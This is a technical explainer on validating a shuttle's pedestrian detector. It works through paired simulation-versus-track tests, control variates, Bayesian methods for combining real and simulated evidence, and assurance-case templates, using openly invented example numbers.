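Even with 300 encounters, the share of real misses that simulation reproduces is uncertain. With 12 of 24 misses reproduced, the 95% interval runs from 29% to 71%. The operator chose demanding encounters because narrowing this interval requires more real misses. At a miss rate of 1%, collecting 24 misses would take about 2,400 encounters. But the 8% miss rate applies only to these demanding encounters.

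Some of the disagreement between simulated and real results may come from variation in the real trials. Suppose a dummy's coat is so close in brightness to the hedge behind it that the detector misses the dummy in half of all real runs. Two real runs would then disagree half the time, and so would a real run and a simulator that always gave the same answer. The operator should repeat some of the real encounters to measure how often their results agree.

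The operator can also reduce false confidence by making the simulated test stricter. In the mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest this where false confidence has the more serious consequences, provided that testers also report the increase in false alarms. Suppose the detector has to report the pedestrian by 20 m in simulation but still by 15 m in reality, and that this raises reproduced misses from 12 to 18 and false alarms from 6 to 30. The stricter test hides half as many real misses, but overall agreement falls from 94% to 88%, so an operator who chose the test with the highest agreement would choose the one that hides more real misses.

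### Failures checked against real objects

If testers with little track time repeat only the simulated failures, they can find false alarms but will miss any test that passed in simulation and would fail on the track. Two older experiments repeated both simulated passes and simulated failures.

*3DB* (2021) presents a tool for finding weaknesses in image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. The tool renders scanned objects in many poses and settings. When it covered household objects in animal-skin textures, a standard classifier lost 90–95% of its accuracy on images it had previously classified correctly. Changing the liquid in a mug changed the classifier's answer at about four fifths of the viewpoints tested.

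To find out whether failures in simulation also occurred in reality, the researchers built a digital model of a studio room. For each object, they selected five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then recreated the scenes in the physical room and photographed them. A phone app helped them match each object's position. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right in both settings or wrong in both.

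That 85% agreement is stronger evidence than the 94% in the shuttle's paired test. The classifier failed on half of the selected renderings, and its results on renderings and photographs disagreed 15% of the time, so it must have been right on between 35% and 65% of the photographs. A program that always predicted success would therefore have agreed with reality at most 65% of the time.

The check varied only the pose and position of the objects, so it does not confirm the findings about textures and liquids. Results also carried over from simulation to reality less reliably for metal objects, such as a hammer and a drill, than for a bowl or a mug. The same problem may arise in street scenes, which contain many reflective cars.

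Fremont and colleagues made a similar comparison with a whole vehicle in 2020. They built a digital copy of their test track from laser scans and photographs, and simulated 1,294 versions of the crossing with the hesitating pedestrian. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of the simulations. They then tested two unsafe, three marginally safe and two clearly safe cases on the track, in 23 runs.

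Of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe and three were false alarms. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe and one was an instance of false confidence. The simulation therefore helped to find dangerous situations, but the percentages apply only to seven hand-picked cases.

The case of false confidence also shows why real runs need to be repeated. The car kept 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. In two other track runs of the same case, the distances were 5.73 m and 6.36 m. Part of the variation came from the trial procedure, in which somebody started the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

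To separate such differences from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues rebuilt four of the track runs from their recorded timings and simulated each five times. On average, the real drive differed from the simulated drives at least three times as much as the simulated drives did from each other. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

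The trial provides little evidence about perception. Fremont and colleagues attributed only one of the six unsafe track runs to a perception failure, in which the software did not detect the dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. They attributed four others to planning and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. A simulator could have reproduced most of these failures whether its images of pedestrians were flawless or poor. The driving software dated from January 2019, so the failure rates are only of historical interest.

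### One simulator, errors in both directions

The 2025 experiments with the model car come closer to isolating perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared real driving with full simulation (software-in-the-loop testing) and with the two hybrids described earlier, vehicle-in-the-loop testing (a real car with simulated sensor data) and mixed reality (virtual obstacles in real sensor data).

The experiment tested two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on real footage, that converted camera images directly into driving commands. The other was a modular system that found obstacles by grouping nearby points from a depth sensor, without a learned detector. The car had to avoid two obstacles on an easy course, on a harder course in the same room, and on a course in a second room. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

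| System and course | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, harder | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
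| Modular system, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

For the camera network, full simulation produced only false alarms on the harder course and only false confidence in the second room. No single correction, such as doubling the simulated failure rate, could fix both errors. An easy test can also make a poor simulator look reliable. On the easy course, testing on simulated images gave the right verdict every time, despite their low similarity to the real ones.

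With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled about 30% too far. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing almost eliminated this error, but the camera network still failed all five runs on the harder course, which suggests that the simulated images caused the failures.

The researchers repeated the harder course with the modular system, but gave its planning software the true positions of the obstacles instead of the sensor's estimates. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. So the earlier real failures had come from perception, and the simulated depth data had hidden them. The average depth error was about 11 cm in the simulated data and 4 cm in the mixed-reality data.

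Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, but each row has only three to eight runs. With so few runs, the two failures in eight for vehicle-in-the-loop can't be reliably distinguished from four in eight. Even the difference between four real failures and none in simulation would arise by chance about one time in 26 if the true failure rates were equal. The locations of the failures add some support for mixed reality. On the harder course, the modular system hit obstacles at the same place in reality and in mixed reality, but hit a different obstacle in the vehicle-in-the-loop runs.

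The mixed-reality results also depend on the real background. They are good evidence for adding a simple virtual obstacle to a real room, but weaker evidence for adding a virtual child to a dark street, where the child's coat has to be rendered to match the street's lighting and the camera's noise. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size cars, though of a different size, but they tested neither.

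### What researchers measure

The 2026 mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that researchers rarely connect differences in sensor data to differences in verdicts. It covers 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications. In 179 of the studies, researchers tried to reduce the reality gap, and in 76 of those they also measured it. In the other 56, they only measured it. Perception was the most common single focus, with 84 studies.

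More than half of the studies (132) directly compare matched simulated and real results. Sixteen have no substantive evaluation, and 15 of those propose a way to reduce the gap between simulated and real results without giving evidence that it works.

The choice of metrics is more revealing:

| What the study measures | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception results | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or trajectory | 96 |
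| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |

Only eight of the studies report a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Sixty-one use metrics from at least two of these four groups, nine from at least three, and three from all four. A study that uses several metrics may still not show that a difference in the images changed the detections, or that the change in detections altered the verdict. The mapping study did not count how many studies show both effects.

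Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired runs that report the full pass/fail table and separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark. For the shuttle, scenarios close to the pass mark would include those in which the detector first reports a pedestrian at 14 to 16 m. Of the 235 studies surveyed, 188 report no public code, data or other material. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so manufacturers may have better paired data that is unpublished.

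### Rules on virtual testing

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the UN forum for vehicle rules, has guidelines for validating automated driving systems. As Lambertenghi and colleagues summarise them, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. When the forum discussed an updated version in June 2023, the chair of the responsible working party described the work as pre-regulatory, according to the session report (UNECE, 2023). GlobalAutoRegs lists a July 2024 proposal to turn the guidelines into provisions for the planned UN rules on automated driving. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, includes an annex of principles for judging whether virtual test tools are credible.

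The recommendation to justify extrapolation is harder for the shuttle operator to meet. A paired test on ten streets satisfies the first recommendation for those streets. To use the simulator for the rest of the route, the operator also needs reasons to expect it to be equally accurate there. Lambertenghi and colleagues treat it as unsolved how many physical comparisons are enough and how far the results of those comparisons extend.

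Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has a more specific procedure. Its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) lets manufacturers predict some of their cars' results by simulation. The manufacturer first documents its simulation, including details of the sensors, and compares virtual with physical tests for each group of scenarios it wants to test virtually. It then simulates a grid of test conditions and predicts a colour-coded result for each cell. Euro NCAP picks cells at random, tests the car physically in those conditions and uses the results to validate the predictions.

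Random selection prevents the manufacturer from preparing the car only for the cells that Euro NCAP will check, but a small sample can still miss a weakness. If the predictions were wrong in five cells of a hypothetical 100-cell grid and Euro NCAP tested ten cells, there would be a 58% chance that it tested none of those five.

The procedure also permits idealised perception. Euro NCAP's draft of the same protocol (2024) defines "perfect perception" to mean that every object has a 100% probability of existing, so a pedestrian's clothing cannot reduce that probability. The simulated car detects an object once it is within an idealised field of view, at the point where the physical sensors would classify it.

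This simplification is reasonable for testing whether the car brakes early and hard enough after a detection, but for testing the detector it is equivalent to the program that always reports a detection. In the invented paired test, that program agreed with reality 92% of the time and reproduced none of the 24 real misses. Only the physical tests could reveal a perception failure. A good prediction under this protocol therefore supports a claim about how the car responds to detected pedestrians, but the shuttle's operator could not cite it as evidence of a low miss rate.

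### From tested scenarios to untested ones

A paired test does not reduce the real testing needed in the conditions it covers. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of simulated passes are real misses, the operator needs 299 independent encounters in which the detector passes in both simulation and reality. The same number of real encounters without a miss would have shown directly, with the same confidence, that the detector misses at most 1% of real encounters. Simulation reduces real testing only if the operator can rely on it for encounters outside the paired test.

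Suppose that 200 of the 300 paired encounters took place on lit streets and 100 on unlit ones. The invented results divide as follows:

| | Lit streets | Unlit streets |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in both | 192 | 78 |
| Missed in both | 5 | 7 |
| Detected only in simulation | 1 | 11 |
| Detected only in reality | 2 | 4 |
| Real misses reproduced | 5 of 6 | 7 of 18 |

The simulator predicted the detector's real accuracy well on lit streets but underestimated its miss rate on unlit ones. On lit streets, real and simulated results agreed in 98.5% of encounters, with miss rates of 3% and 3.5% respectively. On unlit streets, the detector missed 18% of real pedestrians but only 11% of simulated ones. A paired test run only on lit streets would not have revealed this gap, because its results did not depend on how well the simulator reproduced camera noise in the dark.

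In the model-car experiments, the simulation's accuracy in a tested scenario did not carry over to an untested one, even though the two scenarios were much more alike. On the easy course, full simulation gave the correct verdict for the camera network in every run. When the researchers moved the obstacles to a bend in the same room, every verdict was wrong.

The operator can test whether simulated accuracy predicts real accuracy by leaving some conditions out when adjusting the simulator. For example, they could adjust it using dry unlit streets and wet lit ones, record its predictions for wet unlit streets, and only then stage real encounters there. If they adjust the simulator again after seeing the results, they need new encounters for the next test. Accurate predictions would support using the simulator for other wet unlit streets along the route, but would provide little evidence about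 its accuracy in snow.

A successful prediction is more convincing if the operator can also explain it. On a wet unlit street, the shuttle's headlights reflect off the road, an effect that is weak on a dry road and less important under street lamps. The operator can photograph a wet road at night and check whether the simulated reflections have the right brightness and shape. They can then vary the strength of the reflections in the simulator. If the miss rate hardly changes, a small error in the reflections is unlikely to matter. If it changes a lot, the operator needs more real encounters with reflections before relying on the simulator.

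Running the encounters in a second simulator is a weaker check, because both programs might use the same simplified model of camera noise and make the same mistake. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that agreement between simulators has not been shown to imply agreement with physical results.

Paired results also apply only to the versions of the detector and simulator that were tested. After retraining, the detector may rely on a detail that the old version did not use and that the simulator renders poorly. A simulator update could make simulated rain more accurate but simulated darkness less accurate. The operator can check for either problem by replaying the stored real recordings through the current detector and rerunning the matching simulated scenes.

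## Combining the three sets of results into one estimate

The shuttle operator now has an open log, a set of staged trials and the 300 paired encounters, in which the detector missed 8% of pedestrians in reality and 6% in simulation. Suppose the operator also simulates 100,000 more encounters, drawn at random from the same demanding scenarios as the paired ones, and the detector misses 5% of pedestrians. As before, all these numbers are invented.

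### The error of pooling

The simplest way to combine these results is to add them up. The real encounters contain 24 misses and the further simulated ones contain 5,000, so the pooled miss rate is

(24 + 5,000) / (300 + 100,000) ≈ 5.0%

If all 100,300 encounters were a random sample of real ones, the 95% interval would run from 4.9% to 5.1%. The real encounters alone give 8%, with a standard error of 1.57 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 5% to 11%. The true rate could be 5%, but the pooled interval rules out 7% and 9%, which the real data don't justify.

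Real encounters make up only 0.3% of the pool, so they barely affect the pooled miss rate. If the detector had missed 60 of the 300 real pedestrians instead of 24, that rate would still round to 5.0%.

The interval is narrow only because it leaves out the simulator's modelling error. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that tests sharing such an error are not independent evidence, so the same mistake may recur many times in the 100,000 encounters. The methods below keep the real and simulated results separate until the operator has stated how they are related.

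### Weighting each condition by its share of use

Reweighting multiplies each condition's miss rate by its share of encounters and adds up the products, and the rates can come from different tests. Here the open log supplies three of the rates, and the staged trial supplies the 12% for unlit nights, where the log has only 40 encounters:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Source | Contribution |
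|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 0.19% | Open log | 0.15 points |
| Rainy day | 12% | 0.42% | Open log | 0.05 points |
| Lit night | 6% | 0.83% | Open log | 0.05 points |
| Unlit night | 2% | 12% | Staged trial | 0.24 points |
| All conditions | 100% | | | 0.49% |

The 12% miss rate was measured only on crossings in dark clothing. If only a quarter of pedestrians on unlit nights wear dark clothing, and the detector never misses the others, the miss rate for unlit nights is 3% and the overall miss rate is 0.31%. Assuming no misses among the others is generous, since 200 runs in light clothing without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, the miss rate for unlit nights would be about 4.1%.

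Both totals are well below 1%, but the detector fails the operator's limit on unlit nights in either case. The total would stay below 1% unless the detector missed more than 37% of pedestrians on unlit nights. The total is useful for predicting how many pedestrians the detector will miss in a year, but not for checking whether it meets the limit.

The open log provides a rough check on the two figures for unlit nights. The detector missed none of the 40 pedestrians recorded in those conditions. If the encounters were independent, this would happen 30% of the time at a miss rate of 3%, but only 0.6% of the time at 12%. The result therefore supports the lower figure, although much less strongly if all 40 encounters came from one or two trips.

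Reweighting assumes that the trial and actual use differ only in how often each condition occurs, and that the miss rate within a condition is the same in both. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which *Batch Predictive Inference* (2024) defines as a change in the distribution of the features while the distribution of outcomes, given the features, stays fixed. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) states that the recorded features must account for the shift completely. Recording only "unlit night" doesn't meet this requirement, because clothing also affects the miss rate and dark coats were far more common in the trial than on the street. Recording clothing as well corrected the estimate from 12% to 3%. If the staged crossings also had an unusually dark hedge behind them, the 3% would still be too high, and no choice of weights for lighting and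 clothing could correct it.

The shares are also estimates, and in the variance formula that Dong and colleagues give for such a sum, the uncertainty in each share is multiplied by the square of the miss rate in that condition. An error in the share of unlit nights therefore matters far more than an equally large error in the share of clear days.

### Using simulation to correct the real estimate

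The paired encounters were slightly harder than average for the simulated detector, which missed 6% of them but only 5% of the further ones. The real detector probably also had a harder sample than average, so its 8% is probably a little too high. The method of control variates turns this reasoning into a correction:

estimate = real rate − β × (simulated rate on paired runs − simulated rate on all runs)

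The coefficient β is the expected change in the real rate for each point of change in the simulated rate. In the paired data, the detector missed 12 of 18 pedestrians in reality when it had missed them in simulation (67%), and 12 of 282 when it had detected them in simulation (4.3%). The difference gives β ≈ 0.62, and the estimate is

8% − 0.62 × (6% − 5%) ≈ 7.4%

When each result is either a hit or a miss, this is the same as reweighting by the simulated result. If 5% of all encounters are simulated misses, 5% × 67% + 95% × 4.3% also gives 7.4%.

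To see how much precision the correction adds, let F be 1 for a real miss and 0 otherwise, and let G be the same for a simulated miss. There are n paired encounters and N further simulated ones, and q = N/(N + n). The paired runs are part of "all runs", so the difference in brackets has a variance of q · Var(G)/n, and its covariance with the real rate is q · Cov(F, G)/n. The variance of the estimate is therefore

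(1/n) × [Var(F) − 2βq · Cov(F, G) + β²q · Var(G)]

This is smallest when β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G). Substituting that value, and writing ρ for the correlation between F and G, gives

[Var(F)/n] × [1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)]

The expression before the second bracket is the variance of the real rate on its own. For the shuttle, ρ is 0.55, so simulation reduces the variance by about 30% and the standard error from 1.57 to 1.31 points. The 100,000 simulated encounters reduce the variance as much as about 127 additional real ones would. Just 3,000 simulated encounters would have reduced it as much as 112 real ones, because the correlation soon limits the gain.

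Simulation also helps least on unlit streets, where the operator most needs it. On lit streets, the correlation between real and simulated misses is 0.76, and unlimited simulation could reduce the variance by 58%. On unlit streets, the correlation is 0.42 and the reduction is at most 17%, so the 100 paired encounters there could give no more precision than about 121 real encounters alone.

Control variates can work even with an inaccurate simulator. If the simulated miss rate were exactly half the real rate in every kind of scene, β would adjust for the difference. But the paired and further encounters must be random samples from the same set of scenarios. Suppose half of the further encounters had been on unlit streets, compared with a third of the paired ones. Based on the paired results for each kind of street, the simulated rate on the further runs would be 7.25% and the correct real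 rate for that mix would be 10.5%. The formula would give only 8.8%, because the simulator understates how much harder unlit streets are. The operator could avoid this error by correcting the lit and unlit results separately and then weighting them.

The 7.4% also applies only to the demanding scenarios, because the operator drew all the encounters from them. The operator still has to reweight it to predict the miss rate on the route.

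### Results from driving and robotics

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied control variates to automated driving. Their simulator reconstructed recorded drives, so they could pair each real drive with a simulated one. They used 138 pairs and 781 further simulations to estimate the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, and the estimate had 82.9% less variance than one from the real drives alone. They calculated that matching that precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives.

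The correlation in that test was above 0.9, probably largely because a reconstructed drive copies the recorded positions of other vehicles. Whether a detector misses a pedestrian depends on finer details, such as the contrast between a coat and the hedge behind it, so an operator should not expect a similar correlation for misses.

In a second test, Luo and colleagues measured how closely a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and adding simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. They then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left fewer pairs for the estimate, and the variance was about 6% lower than with all 200 real tests alone. Luo and colleagues equate the improvement with 38% more real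 testing, but that figure doesn't count the pairs used for training. Based on the measured variances, the improvement was equivalent to about 12 more real tests.

Prediction-powered inference is a closely related family of methods for combining a few human labels with many machine predictions. Its original form sets β to 1, which for the shuttle would give an estimate of 7.0% with a standard error of 1.41 percentage points. Later versions estimate β from the data. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians have used equivalent estimators since the 1970s.

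Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used prediction-powered inference to evaluate a robot arm that picks up objects. They combined 60 paired trials with hundreds or thousands of additional simulations and calculated how many real trials alone would have given an equally narrow interval.

| Control software and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
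|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, three positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether the trials included one difficult starting position. The simulator correctly ranked this position as harder than the others, but it could not predict which of the three easier positions the robot would do well from. A shuttle simulator might similarly show a good correlation over all conditions because it makes night harder than day, but still be useless for predicting which pedestrians the detector will miss at night.

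The method's guarantee requires that all the environments come from one distribution. However, the real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulations used models from a separate online collection. Badithela and colleagues removed models with no real counterpart and acknowledge that no suitable collection of matched objects exists. The method produced narrower intervals, but the real trials could not show whether those intervals contained the true success rate as often as guaranteed.

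### Small samples and rare misses

Estimating β adds error. Mani and colleagues show that, for normally distributed data and unlimited simulation, the correction improves the estimate only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for n = 20 pairs and 0.06 for n = 300. They also show that using the same pairs to estimate β and to calculate the interval can make the interval too narrow. To avoid this, they split the pairs in half, apply the β estimated from each half to the other half, and average the two results.

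Badithela and colleagues raise a similar objection to the intervals in Sim2Val, which rely on an estimated variance that can be too low when there are few pairs. To check this, they treated one simulator setting as reality, which gave them many more "real" results to compare with. As they added simulations, the Sim2Val intervals tended to contain the true value less often. Their own method uses intervals that are valid for any number of trials, provided that the score has a known minimum and maximum. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), another framework for evaluating robots, uses the same kind of interval. It assigns about nine tenths of the permitted error rate to the correction and the rest to the simulated average, since the few real trials cause most of the uncertainty.

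If the paired and further encounters have different mixes of conditions, the operator also has to decide which mix the estimate should describe. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) derives separate estimators for the mix in the labelled data, the mix in the unlabelled data and the mix in the two combined. For the shuttle, these would be the mixes in the paired encounters, in the further simulations and in both together.

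Control variates don't help with the test the operator cares about most, 299 real encounters without a miss. With no real misses, the covariance in the data is zero, so β is zero and the simulated results drop out of the estimate. The formula then gives a miss rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, which is obviously wrong, and the operator has to go back to the upper bound of 1%. Control variates can make estimates more precise for demanding scenarios, where there are dozens of real misses, but they can't reduce the number of real encounters needed in a test that a good detector should pass without a miss.

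### Discounting simulated evidence

Bayesian methods can use simulation even when the real test found no misses, because they let the assessor include beliefs from outside that test. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, and updates it with the test results.

One Bayesian method, known as a power prior, counts each simulated encounter as a fraction of a real one. If the assessor has almost no other prior information, the shuttle's results depend on that fraction as follows:

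| Weight of a simulated encounter | Equivalent real encounters | Estimated miss rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0% | 1.57 points |
| 1/1,000 | 100 | 7.25% | 1.30 points |
| 1/100 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.64 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5.0% | 0.07 points |

Even a weight as low as 1/100 gives a 95% interval from about 4.4% to 7.0%, which excludes the 8% that the operator observed on real streets. Discounting assumes that the simulator is right on average but less informative than reality. If the simulator is biased, discounting reduces the bias in the combined estimate but doesn't remove it, and at any fixed weight per run, enough simulated runs will outweigh the real data. The operator can limit this effect by fixing the total weight of the simulation, for example at 100 encounters, however many runs there are.

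Modelling the bias directly is usually better. In the paired data, the real miss rate is 2 points above the simulated one, with a standard error of 1.41 points. An assessor with no prior opinion about the bias would add the 2 points to the simulated 5% and get 7%, just as prediction-powered inference does with β set to 1. If the assessor had instead been 95% sure beforehand that the two rates differed by no more than about 2 points, the estimate would be 5.7%, with a standard error of 0.82 points. The extra precision comes entirely from the assessor's trust in the simulator. If that trust came from experience with lit streets, the estimate for unlit ones would be too low and its margin of error too narrow.

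### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only part of one and fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. Suppose the assessor is prepared to say, with confidence θ, that the miss rate is at most some low value ε. The operator wants to show that it is at most a higher limit b. Among all the priors that agree with the assessor's statement, the least favourable one puts a probability of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n real encounters without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets the limit is therefore at least

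θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Let ε be 0.1% and b be 1%. If paired tests and simulation have made the assessor 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, then 83 real encounters without a miss are enough to reach 95% confidence in the 1% limit. The number rises to 173 at 80% prior confidence and 326 at 50%. The last number is higher than the 299 in the ordinary test because the pessimistic prior starts with even odds that the detector exceeds the 1% limit. The formula also reproduces the 69 million miles mentioned earlier for an assessor with prior confidence in a fleet's safety.

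The method is conservative only about the part of the prior that the assessor left open. It accepts the 90% as given and assumes that the real encounters are independent and representative. If the simulation results were misleading and the detector's true miss rate is 2%, the detector has a 19% chance of completing 83 encounters without a miss, compared with 0.2% for 299. Dong and colleagues remark that the prior knowledge such methods need is hard to gather for machine-learning software.

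### Joining an operational profile to local robustness tests

In 2021 Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed a reliability model that looks for some of this knowledge in the network's behaviour around known inputs. Dong and colleagues, who include Zhao, later extended it. The model applies to classifiers and estimates the probability that the next input in actual use will be misclassified. It has four steps:

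1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from operational data how often an input will fall in each cell.
3. Test random inputs within each cell to find the share that the network misclassifies.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the products.

This method also reweights results, but it uses tiny regions of input, called cells, instead of conditions such as "unlit night". For images, a cell contains every picture that differs from a central one by no more than a small amount in any pixel. There are far too many cells to test them all, so the extended model samples cells around real images and weights them by how common similar images are. For the shuttle, it would combine real images from the open log with computed variations on them.

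Dong and colleagues demonstrated the model on a problem in which each input is a point in a square and the network predicts the point's colour. Points of different colours were at least 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. The model estimated a misclassification rate of 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490%. That bound looks too low, because their formula gives about 0.88% with the variance they report.

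Even 0.88% is well below the network's 1.8% error on its ordinary test set. In two other synthetic problems, the published upper bounds were 0.83% and 0.53%, while the test errors were 8.0% and 0.79%. Unless the test sets were unusually hard, the model underestimated the error in all three cases.

One of its assumptions may explain part of the gap. Most cells contain no labelled data, so the model treats the network's majority prediction within a cell as the correct label. This works if the network is right more often than not in every cell. If it is wrong throughout a cell, the model records no errors there. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge, and no labelled image resembles that scene. The detector would output "no pedestrian" for every small variation of the image, and the model would count the detector as perfectly reliable there.

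## The argument from test results to a generalisation claim

However the shuttle operator combines the results, the estimate applies only to encounters like those in the tests. The shuttle will also meet pedestrians unlike any of them, such as someone in a wet poncho beside a hedge. To claim that the detector will find these people too, the operator needs reasons to treat the tested encounters as a guide to the untested ones, and those reasons are the core of the assurance case.

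### Templates for a learned component

Bloomfield and colleagues' report for Dstl includes a template from the safety consultancy Adelard for sensors that rely on machine learning. The template first separates what the network does from everything else the sensor has to do. Ordinary laboratory tests can show that the shuttle's camera withstands heat and damp, so that part of the case needs no new methods.

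The claim that the network recognises objects well enough has two branches. The development branch covers the choice of algorithm, the software tools, the data and the training, while the trials branch covers real and simulated tests. Development gives an assessor an initial belief about the sensor's reliability, which the trials then confirm or revise. A further claim is that the two branches together justify enough confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call this claim extremely important and technically challenging, and suggest conservative Bayesian inference as one way to support it.

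Developers also have to show that they have looked for sources of doubt, using operating experience, failure analysis and workshops. The template lists five defeaters for the trials branch. The last column applies them to the shuttle:

| Defeater | Suggested remedies | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed test equipment | Validate the test method, audit the tests | A clock error turns reports made in time into misses |
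| Flawed test process | Validate the test method, audit the tests | Staff extend a failed test until it passes |
| Too little data | Calculate early how much data the safety target requires, extend the trials, make better use of all data | The log has 40 encounters on unlit nights |
| Unrealistic trials or simulation | Combine simulations of different realism, run focused trials of the difficult aspect | The simulator draws unlit streets too bright |
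| Untested critical situations | Recreate faults from past incidents, sample rare cases, analyse the spread of test cases | Nobody has tested a child behind a parked van |

The template mainly recommends further research for two other defeaters. The first is that developers lack validated models for inferring a sensor's reliability from such varied evidence. The second is that metrics from different kinds of test are hard to compare and combine. The template therefore shows where real and simulated results must agree, but not how closely.

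AMLAS, the method of Paterson and colleagues, divides the argument differently. Its fifth stage concerns the trained network. A developer who uses testing to show that the network meets a safety requirement has to show that the network passed, that the test data were sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement, and that the test platform was similar enough to the one in use. Suppose the shuttle's detector finds 99.9% of simulated pedestrians on an office computer. The detector passes, but the claim about the data would be undermined if the simulated streets were unrealistically bright, and the claim about the platform would be undermined if the office computer differed from the shuttle's.

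The two approaches also need different test samples. Paterson and colleagues want testers to adopt an adversarial mindset and collect more of the realistic cases likely to cause trouble. As with the debug testing described earlier, the miss rate on such a sample does not estimate the miss rate in use. The Bayesian calculation in the Adelard template needs encounters that represent ordinary use. The shuttle operator needs both samples and should report their results separately.

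In the sixth stage of AMLAS, deployment, the developer lists the assumptions made about the vehicle's hardware, software, sensors and surroundings, checks them against the actual vehicle and tests the installed component. The developer must also show that a person or part of the system will respond acceptably if an assumption fails in service.

Under either approach, the developer still has to get from a score on a sample to performance in use. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, write this step as an implication:

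if E(S) > t, then P(G | A) > r

Here S is the test sample, E(S) is the score on it and t is the pass mark. A is the set of assumptions about the operating conditions, G is the behaviour that safety requires and r is the required probability of that behaviour. For the shuttle, G is a report by the 15 m point and r is 99%.

Burton and colleagues ask developers to justify the implication in a separate confidence argument. This argument must show that the sample can reveal the relevant faults, that it represents the inputs in use, and that the score is related to the required behaviour. It must also show that the results extend to the whole range of inputs, even where failures have undiscovered causes.

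### Seven premises for the shuttle

The operator wants to claim that version 3.1 of the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians in each of the four conditions on the route. The argument has seven premises:

1. The list of conditions covers the shuttle's actual use.
2. Results from ordinary service meet the limit in common conditions.
3. Controlled trials cover the known difficult conditions, and the detector meets the limit there.
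4. Simulation agrees with reality where the operator ran both.
5. The remaining conditions lie within the range where the operator checked the simulator against reality.
6. All the evidence concerns the version and sensors in service.
7. Unlisted conditions are rare, or the shuttle detects them and responds safely.

Small doubts about the premises add up. If an assessor gave each of the seven premises a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all were true would be about 70% if the premises were independent, and could be as low as 65% if they were not.

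*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) extends this kind of calculation by formalising an AMLAS-style argument to compute confidence values from evidence about the model and its operation. However, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) warns that such methods need reliable confidence values for each part of the argument, and that those values are uncertain and partly subjective. A single overall number can also hide which premise is weakest, so the operator has to examine each one.

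### The list of conditions

The shuttle's list distinguishes four combinations of light and weather. It leaves out clothing, although the detector missed 12% of dummies in dark clothing and none in light clothing on the same unlit street. The operator can add clothing to the list, but other unlisted factors, such as an umbrella or the colour of a wall, might also affect detection.

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid raise the more basic objection that people divide the world by weather, lighting and road layout, whereas a network works with arrays of numbers and may group scenes quite differently. They cite a detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus, and the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test vehicle kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about the pedestrian's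 path. In their view, a more detailed list of conditions written by people will close a few more gaps but may also create unjustified confidence.

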